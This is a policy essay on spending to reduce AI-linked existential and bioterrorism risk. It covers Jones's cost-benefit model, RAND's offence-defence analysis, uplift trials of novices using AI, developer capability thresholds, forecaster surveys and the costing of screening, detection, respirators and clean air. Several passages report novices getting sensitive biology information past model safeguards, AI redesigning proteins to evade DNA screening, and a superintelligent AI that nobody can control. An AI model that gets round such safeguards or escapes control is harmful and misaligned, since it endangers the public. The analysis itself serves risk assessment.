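In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) considers the chance that AI leads to human extinction, either through people who use it to create a lethal virus or through a superintelligent AI that nobody can control. He begins with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

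In his model, a representative person divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction, which arrives after about ten years. Spending x per person changes the risk as follows:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

Here δ₀ is the risk without spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, N is the number of people, and α measures how well the money works. Jones sets α using ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if the country spent a year's GDP on the problem. The person should spend until the consumption given up is worth as much as the extra chance of staying alive.

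With Jones's baseline values, the budget should be 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The table shows how the recommended budget changes when one value changes at a time.

| Parameter | Baseline | Optimal share of GDP with a lower value | Optimal share of GDP with a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending (δ₀) | 1% | 8.3% (at 0.5%) | 23.2% (at 2%) |
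| Share of risk that money can remove (φ) | 50% | 5.9% (at 20%) | 20.8% (at 80%) |
| Share of removable risk that a year's GDP removes (ξ) | 50% | 7.2% (at 20%) | 12.5% (at 80%) |
| Value of a statistical life | $10m | 8.3% (at $5m) | 20.2% (at $15m) |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 16.9% (at 5) | 10.2% (at 20) |

None of this counts future generations. If Jones includes a future population as large as today's, the optimal share rises to 29.5 percent. He also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs. But in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was too small or the spending did too little. Making φ or ξ five times smaller than in the baseline, or δ₀ ten times smaller, also brings optimal spending to zero. Gilson (2026) reports Jones's conclusion as spending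 at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

The large shares don't fit the ordinary cost-benefit rule. In slides from August 2025, Jones notes that at the baseline, spending a year's GDP would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. That costs about $85,000 per person, but a quarter-point cut in the risk of death is worth only $25,000 at $10 million per life. Even the first dollar spent would avoid only about 40 cents of expected loss. The model's large shares appear to result from treating ten years of spending as if it cost one year's consumption. If all ten years were counted, optimal spending at the baseline would be zero.

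Jones also has a simpler estimate. It assumes that 1 percent more spending lowers the risk by 0.01 percent of its level, that the risk is 1 percent, and that a life is worth 180 years of consumption. Multiplying these (0.01 × 1% × 180) gives 1.8 percent of GDP, or about 0.18 percent a year (roughly $55 billion) if spread over ten years. This is still a large budget, but the assumed effect of spending on risk is a guess. The August slides end with a figure between the two estimates, a third of 1 percent of GDP, or $100 billion, which Jones considers straightforward to justify.

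Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a different model and reach an even larger figure. They find that society should be willing to pay at least 10 percent of consumption every year, even with a very low estimate of the risk. But they assume that the payment removes the danger completely, which no government can achieve through spending.

Jones's percentages cover the death of everyone from any AI-related cause, and the remedies he suggests include slowing AI development and funding safety research, so they should not be used as a budget for defence against misuse. His method can still be applied to misuse. It multiplies a person's risk of death by the value of a life and by the share of the risk that money can remove. If an attack that kills a million Americans has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the average American's risk of dying in one is about 0.03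 percent over a decade, a thirtieth of Jones's baseline. Spending against a risk that small is worthwhile only if defence works much better per dollar than he assumes.

### Objections and replies

Critics can fairly say that the probabilities are guesses. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses a forecasting tournament to estimate added mortality of between 0.002 and 0.04 percent during a dangerous period, a twentyfold range. Shulman and Thornley reply that the estimates only have to exceed a low threshold for their conclusion to hold. That is true of their package, but the threshold matters, since a risk of 0.1 percent would justify no spending in Jones's model.

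Hirji, in *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits*, reported in January 2026 that the US Environmental Protection Agency had stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone because it considered its past estimates too uncertain. The agency still counts the cost to industry. A former head of its air office objected that it could have published a range instead. A range is also the better choice for a defence budget, because counting only the costs will always make doing nothing look best.

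A small reduction in a rare risk is also impossible to verify. If no catastrophe happens in ten years, nobody can tell whether its probability was 1.85 or 1.75 percent. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a large set of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that their package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one world in a thousand. This makes the claim easier to understand but adds no evidence for it. A government can at least check intermediate results, such as whether a detection network finds outbreaks sooner.

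The harder problem is that the spending may not reduce the risk at all. Shulman and Thornley assume that $400 billion cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. With Jones's baseline values, the same sum would cut it by about 0.005 points, a twentieth as much. The two figures cover different sets of risks, and neither comes from a measured effect. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines a similar problem for AI regulators, who can guarantee limits on both risk and delay only if they know the minimum productivity of safety work. A finance ministry would need to know a similar minimum for defence spending before it could guarantee a given level of protection for a fixed sum.

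Measures can also make each other less useful. In Shulman and Thornley's illustration, an engineered pathogen has a 10 percent chance of infecting more than 1,000 people, and a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it does, so the total risk is 1 percent. Safer research would halve the first chance, and a detection network would halve the second. Either measure alone would reduce the total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would reduce it by only another quarter of a point. An office that evaluated the measures separately and added the results would overstate their combined benefit.

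Very large programmes also draw on the same income. In *Death and Destruction*, Martin and Pindyck (2017) describe a society that faces five possible catastrophes. Averting any one of them passes a cost-benefit test on its own, but it may be right to avert only three, because people become less willing to give up consumption as they have less left. This would matter a great deal at Jones's 15.8 percent of GDP, but it matters little at $30 billion a year, about 0.1 percent of American GDP.

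Finally, the money could save lives elsewhere. *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that some charities in poor countries save a life for about $5,000, roughly 1/2,000 of the $10 million per life in Jones's calculations. But the same comparison would rule out most road safety spending in rich countries, whose governments mainly pay to protect their own citizens.

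Domestic health care is a fairer comparison. Health economists often value a quality-adjusted life-year (a year of life in full health) at $50,000. Shulman and Thornley call this figure outdated and calculate that at $100,000 their 0.1-point cut in risk is worth about $412 billion, barely more than the package costs. At $50,000 the cut would be worth half that, and the package as a whole would cost more than it is worth unless it reduced the risk by more. They believe many of the individual measures would still be worth their cost. So a government that can save lives more cheaply in its hospitals should do that before it buys the less cost-effective parts of the package.

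### What a tenfold error does

An example with made-up figures shows how much the answer depends on each estimate. Suppose an attack that would kill a million people has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, for an expected annual loss of $100 billion. Suppose also that every $10 billion of yearly spending halves the remaining risk. The first $10 billion avoids $50 billion of expected loss, the second avoids $25 billion, and the fourth avoids only $6.25 billion. The government should stop at about $28 billion, because beyond that each extra dollar avoids less than a dollar of expected loss.

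| Assumption changed | Loss avoided by the first dollar | Best yearly budget | Yearly chance of attack that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6.90 | $28bn | 0.14% |
| Probability 10% | $69 | $61bn | 0.14% |
| Probability 0.1% | $0.69 | nothing | 0.1% |
| 10 million deaths | $69 | $61bn | 0.014% |
| 100,000 deaths | $0.69 | nothing | 1% |
| $1bn halves the risk | $69 | $6bn | 0.014% |
| $100bn halves the risk | $0.69 | nothing | 1% |

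A tenfold rise in probability or deaths roughly doubles the best budget, while a tenfold fall reduces it to zero. If defence is ten times as effective, the government should spend less, because it can remove most of the risk cheaply. It should spend nothing if defence is only a tenth as effective.

Underestimating the probability can cost more than overestimating it. Suppose the government spends $28 billion a year because it believes the probability is 1 percent. If the true figure is 0.1 percent, it wastes about $19 billion a year compared with spending nothing. If the true figure is 10 percent, the country is about $97 billion a year worse off than it would be with the best budget.

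## Does biology favour the attacker?

Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, concluded in 2025 that biology favours the attacker. Their *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* compares attackers and defenders on five points, or "asymmetries", four of which favour the attacker. Turner summarises their reasons in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025).

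| Asymmetry | Side it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of spread | Attacker | A pathogen multiplies as soon as someone releases it, while a vaccine takes months or years to develop, test, make and distribute |
| Cost | Attacker | Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccines, stockpiles and response staff cost billions, indefinitely |
| Number of possible threats | Attacker | Humans have more than 1,500 known pathogens; the attacker picks one, and the defender must prepare for all |
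| Tolerance for failure | Attacker | The attacker can fail and try again, while one failure of defence could be a catastrophe |
| Access to tools and knowledge | Defender, for now | Governments, universities and drug companies have more money and equipment and can share their work, while attackers must hide |

### The historical record

Attackers have achieved much less than this list suggests. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had hundreds of millions of dollars and several members with scientific training. It released biological agents repeatedly in the early 1990s and, as far as anyone knows, killed nobody with them. Its nerve gas did kill people, most notoriously on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Al-Qaeda began work on biological weapons in Afghanistan in the late 1990s and had none that worked when the American invasion of 2001 ended the project. A state carried out the worst biological attacks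 of the last century. Japan's army killed at least thousands of people in China with biological weapons during the Second World War.

These failures change the cost comparison, because the price of one pathogen leaves out the cost of failed attempts. Suppose, with made-up figures, that an attempt costs $500,000 and one in a hundred succeeds. A success then costs $50 million on average, which is still little compared with a vaccine programme but more than most extremists can raise. If better advice raised the success rate to one in ten, the average cost would fall to $5 million, even if equipment prices stayed the same. AI could shift the balance mainly by raising the success rate in this way. The defender's billions also buy protection against natural epidemics, so only part of that spending counts as the cost of stopping attackers.

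Covid-19 supports the point about speed. Regulators approved the first vaccines in record time, about eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, but by then the disease had killed about 1.5 million people. However, in 2003 health services stopped SARS, a related virus, without a vaccine after about 8,000 cases, by isolating patients and quarantining their contacts. SARS was easier to contain because patients were most infectious once they were visibly ill. Speed of spread also gives no advantage to an attacker whose agent does not pass from person to person.

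The figure of 1,500 pathogens overstates the defender's task. Most of them spread poorly between people or cause mild disease, and state weapons programmes concentrated on a few well-studied agents. Engineered variants could lengthen the list. An mRNA researcher whose laboratory contributed to Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine has claimed in War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, that adversaries can now design and deploy engineered threats in weeks. The claim looks too strong, and the researcher is asking Congress for mRNA research money. Another article in the magazine cites the US National Academies, which concluded in March 2025 that biological design tools still lacked the necessary understanding, and adds that the tools cannot yet create a pandemic-capable pathogen from scratch.

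Aum partly supports RAND's view that attackers can tolerate failure, since the cult failed for years and kept trying. But each attempt gives the police something to notice, and al-Qaeda ran out of time. A single failure of defence is catastrophic only when the agent spreads well enough to start an epidemic. In 1984 members of a religious commune in Oregon made 751 people ill by contaminating restaurant food, and nobody died. Anthrax letters killed five Americans in 2001.

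The FBI concluded that the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. Training more people to work with dangerous agents strengthens a government's defences, but it also slightly enlarges the group of people who could carry out an attack.

Few groups have ever attempted a biological attack, so the record can't rule out a disaster. It does suggest that money and motive were not enough, and that practical skill was a large part of what the failed groups lacked. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* splits the path to disaster into six parameters, from the number of people with the resources and intent, through technical and operational success, to the chance of an epidemic and the number of deaths. Studies of AI uplift mostly address technical success, and usually only part of it.

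### Uplift in the laboratory

The best evidence on practical skill comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The staff judging the results did not know which group a sample came from.

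Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2 percent) completed it, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) in the internet group. The difference is far too small to show that AI made people worse, but the trial was also too small to rule out that AI helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

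They therefore ran a further, unplanned analysis that pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could plausibly have made success either less or more likely. For the core sequence alone, the interval runs from 0.69 to 2.35. Even at the top of that range, about 15 novices in 100 would finish the sequence, compared with 7 in 100 without AI.

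Other results point to modest help from AI. More of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. They also succeeded at growing human cells about six days earlier, and 69 percent of them managed it, compared with 55 percent of the others. The models gave worse advice on assembling DNA, often making errors that a novice could not recognise. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than people who used them less. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching.

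The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants had a stocked laboratory and did not have to obtain materials in secret or join the separate tasks into one project. But they had only eight weeks, four hours of training in using AI, and models that are now more than a year old. A determined group would have more time and could use better models. Hong and colleagues warn against reading their result as the worst case. No one has published a similar trial with 2026 models.

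### Uplift in knowledge and planning

AI helps novices much more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of problems related to biosecurity, some of which took up to 13 hours. With AI, the novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four problem sets with expert scores, they beat experts who had no AI. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes a question, so the comparison may overstate the novices' advantage. About 90 percent of the participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

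Zhang and colleagues used models of the same generation as the laboratory trial, so newer technology can't explain the gap between fourfold and 1.4-fold. The gap more likely exists because answering a question about an experiment is a different skill from doing one. Zhang and colleagues also found that the models alone often scored higher than novices who used them, which means the users were wasting some of the help. That part of the gap could close even if the models don't improve, as people learn to use them or software takes over more of the work.

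Studies of whether AI helps people plan a biological attack have had mixed results. According to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), an early exercise had three groups of students use chatbots to plan an attack, but it had no comparison group. RAND then randomly assigned 45 people to teams with and without AI, and the teams with AI did not produce significantly better plans. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator: Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a test in which Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a weapon, with or without a version of Claude that had no safeguards. Zhang and colleagues report that AI improved the plans notably, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. The institute listed no comparable trial at the six other developers it reviewed.

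In a planning study, a grader rates a written plan but nobody tests whether it would work, and a good plan may fail at the first practical step. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that models can already guide motivated users through developing a weapon. Models may be able to give this guidance, but the laboratory trial shows how much can go wrong when a beginner tries to follow it. The planning results matter more for people who already have laboratory skills but lack knowledge of one particular step, and there is little public evidence about how much AI helps them.

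### What the developers conclude

Anthropic sets two thresholds for models' biological and chemical capabilities, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. *CB Threat Models* defines a model as having CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make or obtain, and then deploy, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage.

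Anthropic's June 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a release), *Claude Fable 5*, treats Mythos 5, Fable 5's more powerful counterpart, as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It calls its finding on CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and states that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached the same conclusions on CB-1 and CB-2 for Claude Opus 5 in July. Its smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 also ships with CB-1 protections, according to Anthropic's transparency pages.

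A "not CB-2" finding is less reassuring than it sounds. The threshold used to refer to help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic changed it in 2026, in what the company calls a clarification. To meet it, a model must now be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. A model that greatly sped up a capable team but could not replace its best scientist would fall short of the new wording. The judgement is also hard for outsiders to check. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that it depends on labour-intensive tests with human participants, and MCNAIR knows of no automated CB-2 test newer than one from May 2026.

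OpenAI's scale is similar. In the 2025 version of its safety framework, a High rating in biology means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI announced in June 2025 that its coming models would reach this level. By 2026 even GPT-5.5 Instant, a fast, everyday model, had the High rating, according to TokenFeed's *OpenAI's fastest model is now a biosecurity concern*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra gives the more severe Critical rating only for cyber security.

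These ratings are precautionary, since a developer may apply the protections only because it can't rule a capability out. They describe what a model might contribute with its safeguards off. They don't cover how many people want to attack or how many of those would get through the laboratory work, so a budget office can't derive a probability of attack from them. It can conclude that expert-level advice on known weapons probably exists, and that its spread depends on safeguards that sometimes fail.

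### What forecasters expect

The main source of probability estimates is a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. In it, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, under various assumptions about AI.

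| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems on a written test | 1.5% |
| AI lets half of non-experts make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row are measures by AI companies to stop users from getting round their models' restrictions, and a legal duty on DNA suppliers to carry out synthesis screening. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives a fuller description of the question. It adds the condition that the most capable models stay closed, so that nobody outside the company can download them. This is a strong assumption, because a safeguard on one company's servers does not restrict an equally capable model on someone's own computer.

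At $10 million per life, 100,000 deaths amount to a loss of $1 trillion. Cutting the yearly risk from 1.25 to 0.4 percent would then be worth $8.5 billion a year, and more if the epidemic were larger. Some of the deaths would be abroad, so a government that counts only its own citizens should use a lower figure. Screening and similar rules cost little by comparison, so they are an obvious thing to fund early if the experts are anywhere near right.

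There is good reason to doubt that the forecasters' 1.5 percent estimate is a reliable guide. Most of them expected no AI to match the top team on the virologists' test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025. If the estimate were reliable, forecasters should have raised their estimates of the risk sharply after that. In a later survey, reported by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, 77 forecasters put the risk for 2028 at a median of 0.3 percent, the same as the old baseline. The comparison is rough because the second panel had different members and a slightly broader question, but it suggests that people raise their estimates more when asked a "what if" question than when the event occurs.

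Parry and colleagues also asked this panel to predict the laboratory trial. The median forecaster expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group to finish the core sequence, and virologists' predictions were less accurate than superforecasters'. After the forecasters learned the results, their median estimate of the chance of an epidemic fell to 0.2 percent. They would raise it to 0.7 percent if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. They thought this unlikely and expected 7 percent of novices with AI to finish in a 2026 repeat and 11 percent in 2030.

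Forecasts in this later survey varied widely around the median. In the first round, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005 percent or less, and a quarter put it at 1 percent or more. With the same value per life, those two estimates correspond to expected losses of $50 million and $10 billion a year. Both surveys also count accidents, such as laboratory leaks, so only part of the risk comes from attackers.

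### How defence can win

An attacker can choose among many pathogens, but they all reach new victims by a few routes: air, surfaces and hands, food and water, or insects. A good filter would still stop a virus engineered to evade a vaccine. Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025) look for physical defences of this kind in *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*. Such defences are pathogen-agnostic, so a defender who relies on them has a handful of routes to cover instead of 1,500 agents.

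Partial protection can greatly reduce an epidemic because its effect compounds with each round of infection. Suppose each infected person infects three others. The tenth round then has about 59,000 new cases for every original one. If filters, masks and distance stop half of all transmissions, each person infects 1.5 others, and the tenth round has only about 58 new cases for every original one, about a thousandth as many. In general, if each person would infect R others, the epidemic shrinks once defenders stop more than 1 − 1/R of transmissions, which is two thirds when R is 3.

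This is nearly the opposite of the software model, in which one missed flaw lets the attacker in. An attacker who starts a hundred outbreaks at once multiplies the number of cases by a hundred but doesn't change the growth rate, so blocking enough transmission still makes every outbreak shrink. This calculation assumes that people are equally protected and mix evenly, which they don't. A virus could keep circulating in crowded homes and prisons while offices stayed safe. Slowing transmission also doesn't help the people whom the attacker infects directly, and they are the only victims if the agent is not contagious.

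Defenders also have money and can work openly. American biodefence spending alone is many times what Aum ever had. Drug companies can test a vaccine on tens of thousands of volunteers and publish the result, whereas a terrorist can hardly test a pathogen on people without exposing the project. AI can also speed up vaccine design and the search for unusual infections, and laboratories with equipment and trained staff are better placed to use its advice than the novices in the Boston trial were.

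Visible preparation might prevent some attacks. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports on a nine-measure RAND strategy from August that treats public health preparedness as a form of deterrence. The strategy's lead author told Axios that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Deterrence should work best on states, which can weigh an attack's likely results against its risks, and worst on a cult that wants the world to end.

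Whether biology favours the attacker therefore depends largely on what the defender has bought. A country that waits for an outbreak before developing a vaccine against that agent faces all four of RAND's disadvantages. Clean air and stocks of respirators remove much of the disadvantage in speed and in the number of threats, but only if they are in place before the outbreak. Few countries have bought enough of them, so in most countries a competent attacker with a contagious agent would still have the advantage today. Such attackers have been very rare, and the evidence so far does not show that AI has made them common.

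## Which biological defences are worth buying?

A government can buy five main kinds of defence against biological attacks: synthesis screening, early detection, respirators, cleaner indoor air and medical countermeasures. Screening and respirators are cheap enough to pay for themselves even if they do fairly little. Nationwide detection, building upgrades and vaccines are harder choices because they can cost billions of dollars a year.

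### Synthesis screening

A company that sells made-to-order DNA can screen an order by comparing the sequence with a database of known pathogens and toxins, and by checking that the customer has a plausible reason for wanting it. If the software finds a match, a specialist decides whether to ship the order, question the customer or call the authorities. Many large suppliers have screened orders voluntarily since 2009, and some screening software is free.

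A legal duty to screen would therefore need little new technology. Suppliers would bear most of the cost, in staff time, while the government would pay for standards, inspections and test orders to check compliance. A reasonable guess for the government's share is tens of millions of dollars a year. If each life is valued at $10 million, even $100 million a year would be justified if the duty lowered the yearly chance of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths by 0.01 percentage points. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected screening combined with safeguards on AI models to achieve a reduction about 85 times as large, if AI let half of non-experts make an influenza virus.

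Inspectors could start work within a year or two of a law being passed, but screening of DNA orders in America is still largely voluntary. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report published in August (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), recommends a duty to check both customers and sequences, with similar checks on buyers of benchtop machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was among those who backed mandatory screening in an open letter in June.

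Lists of known pathogens are becoming a weaker basis for screening. In 2025, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues showed that AI design tools could rewrite dangerous proteins so that most commercial screening software missed them, a finding cited in the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The team used computer predictions to judge whether the rewritten proteins would still work, and updated software caught about 97 percent of those most likely to. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, which followed the White House's July 2025 AI plan, judged that designing new organisms was still well beyond the best AI systems, but warned that updates to the lists could quickly fall behind.

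Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want the rules to depend on what a sequence does, whether or not it resembles anything on a list. Predicting what a sequence does is a research problem, and no single supplier gains enough from solving it to pay for the work. CSIS's first recommendation is therefore to fund the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US agency that develops technical standards.

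### Early detection

Doctors test for diseases that a patient might plausibly have, so a new pathogen can spread for weeks before anyone looks for it. Metagenomic sequencing reads a sample of all the genetic material in sewage or in swabs from travellers, and software searches for any sequence whose share keeps growing. This method can in principle find a pathogen that nobody has seen before.

The best practical evidence for early detection comes from a CDC programme that swabs volunteers among passengers arriving at airports. It found two Omicron subvariants, one 7 days and the other 43 days before anyone else reported them in the United States. But Omicron was a form of a virus laboratories already knew how to find. There is much less evidence that sequencing can pick out an unknown virus from the thousands of harmless ones in a city's sewage.

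The $122 billion national network in Shulman and Thornley's package would cost roughly $18 billion to build and a little over $10 billion a year to run. CDC's existing wastewater system, which mostly tests for particular known pathogens, cost about $125 million in 2025.

Sensitivity explains much of the difference. Suppose infections double every four days. A network that can detect a disease once one person in 1,000 has caught it will raise the alarm 13 days earlier than one that can detect it only at one in 100. If sensitivity grows in proportion to the amount of sequencing, the more sensitive network costs ten times as much, and gaining another 13 days would multiply the cost by ten again. Full national coverage is therefore a poor first purchase. A new disease from abroad will probably pass through a large airport or city early on. Monitoring a hundred well-chosen sites would cost $200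 million a year, assuming $2 million each, which is about a fiftieth of the national network's running cost. They could open within a year or two.

An alarm also has to lead to action. In early 2020 American officials knew about the new coronavirus, but CDC's first test kits were faulty and the country lost weeks. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose a Biological Early Warning Trust Fund, which would pay for monitoring over several years and release emergency money automatically. They also want a law to set how much of the country the system covers and how fast it must detect a threat. The law would also need a standard for false alarms, since BioWatch, an older American network of air samplers, produced them repeatedly.

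Support for better detection is broad. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), written after a series of crisis exercises at RAND, lists biological surveillance and early warning among the capabilities that would better prepare the US government for advanced AI. Such exercises can show officials what they would want to know in an emergency, but not how much sequencing is worth paying for.

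### A stockpile of respirators

An elastomeric respirator is a rubbery half-mask with replaceable filters that workers in dusty trades already use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* puts the price at $20 to $40 and the number of essential workers in the United States at about 50 million, so a mask for each of them would cost $1 billion to $2 billion. The facepiece often keeps for ten years, which makes the yearly cost $100 million to $200 million. Filters typically expire after five years, so a second set, at perhaps $10 per worker, would add $50 million a year.

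Other sources suggest higher prices, shorter lifespans or a different mix of respirators. The National Academies' *Reusable Elastomeric Respirators in Health Care* (2019) used a price of $25 to $50 per half-mask and assumed that stock lasts five years. *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators in Increasing Respiratory Protection* (Walker, Straus and colleagues, 2024) cites a recommendation by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to hold 58 million half-masks, enough for 150 days with some loss and damage. Gryphon also recommended that a tenth of government stockpiles be powered respirators, which blow filtered air to the wearer and suit people with beards or religious headwear. The National Academies priced these at $500 to $800.

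| Stockpile | Purchase | Years before replacement | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million half-masks at $20 | $1bn | 10 | $100m |
| 50 million half-masks at $40 | $2bn | 10 | $200m |
| 50 million half-masks at $50 | $2.5bn | 5 | $500m |
| 58 million half-masks at $50 | $2.9bn | 10 | $290m |
| 45 million half-masks at $20–40 and 5 million powered respirators at $500–800 | $3.4–5.8bn | 10 | $340–580m |
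| 7.5 billion disposable N95s at $1 (one a day for 50 million people for 150 days) | $7.5bn | 5 | $1.5bn |

These figures leave out storage, filter replacement and spare batteries. Even so, a few million powered respirators can cost more than all the half-masks together, so it would be worth finding out how many workers need one. The Federation suggests that the government promise to buy cheaper, quieter models if someone develops them.

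Disposable masks are the most expensive way to protect a given number of people for 150 days, despite their low unit price. In 2022 the Strategic National Stockpile held about 540 million, which would last 50 million workers less than 11 days at one a day. Reusable half-masks also need only about 1.5 percent of the warehouse space that an equivalent supply of disposables would take up.

Research into how long stockpiled respirators last deserves its own budget. The US workplace safety institute, NIOSH, doesn't require manufacturers to set a shelf life for respirators that filter only particles. *Tips for Managing Personal Protective Equipment in Your Stockpile* (Moore, Greenawald and Cichowicz) discusses how stockpile managers can tell whether old stock still protects. If tests on samples allowed the government to keep half-masks for 15 years instead of ten, the average yearly cost of replacing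 50 million of them at $40 each would fall from $200 million to about $133 million.

A half-mask protects mainly because it seals well. American workplace regulators assume that a properly fitted one cuts the particles a wearer inhales by 90%. An expert at Walker and colleagues' meeting presented modelling in which a well-fitted N95 was enough in most situations, except when people shared a workspace for long periods. Half-masks did better because less air leaked round the edges. The advantage of a better seal is harder to demonstrate in hospitals, where randomised trials comparing disposable respirators with surgical masks have mostly found no clear difference in infections, partly because staff took them off between patients or caught the disease elsewhere.

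The usual complaints about half-masks are that they are uncomfortable and make communication harder. In a 2016 survey of 1,152 health workers, respondents still preferred them to N95s in high-risk situations, and in a larger survey in 2021, about half preferred reusable respirators. Walker and colleagues' meeting included manufacturers, who have an interest in the conclusion, and considered only health care. Outside hospitals, few employers have staff who can check the fit. American rules normally require a medical evaluation and other steps before an employer hands out a half-mask. The Federation wants the regulator to announce in advance which steps it would drop in an emergency.

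The stockpile is probably worth buying even if its results are modest. If each life is valued at $10 million, a stockpile that costs $200 million a year breaks even by preventing an average of 20 deaths a year. The Federation cites historical extrapolations that put the chance of another pandemic in the next 20 years at 4 to 11 percent or more. At those odds, the stockpile would have to save between 3,400 and 9,800 people per pandemic to break even. The most expensive reusable mix in the table would break even at fewer than 30,000, compared with the more than one million Americans killed by Covid-19.

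Walker and colleagues recommend ordering 200,000 masks immediately, for about $10 million, to protect a large share of the hospital workers most at risk in the first months of a severe outbreak. They would spread the stockpile's purchases over the masks' shelf life so that manufacturers have steady orders. Over ten years, that means buying 5 million masks a year, and half of essential workers would still have none after five years. Buying faster at first would protect people sooner but leave factories with little work later. Either way, the stockpile needs a new budget line, because it has traditionally bought products that have no commercial market, and the emergency funds that paid for masks during the pandemic have run out.

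### Cleaner indoor air

Buildings can remove airborne pathogens by replacing indoor air with outdoor air, by filtering it, or by killing microbes with ultraviolet light. Engineers often use the Wells-Riley equation to estimate the effect on infection:

P = 1 − e^(−Iqpt/Q)

P is the chance that a person in the room becomes infected, I is the number of infectious people there, q is the rate at which each gives off infectious doses, p is how much air a person breathes per hour, t is the time in hours, and Q is the flow of clean air. Quadrupling the flow of clean air lowers a 50 percent chance of infection to 16 percent, and a 10 percent chance to 2.6 percent. The equation assumes that air mixes evenly, so it overstates the protection for someone face to face with an infectious person.

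Far-ultraviolet light, at a wavelength of about 222 nanometres, damages microbes but hardly penetrates the living layers of human skin or the eye, so lamps can run in occupied rooms. In room-sized tests it has removed more than 90 percent of airborne microbes, as much as a very powerful ventilation system would. The lamps produce some ozone, so the room still needs ventilation.

There is less evidence that these measures prevent disease. In Italy's Marche region, classrooms with mechanical ventilation had at least 74 percent fewer Covid-19 infections, but only about 3 percent of classrooms had it, and those schools may have differed in other ways. A randomised trial of older ultraviolet technology in Australian care homes found about a tenth fewer respiratory infections, a difference that could be due to chance. The ultraviolet units treated shared areas, but residents could still infect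 each other in bedrooms.

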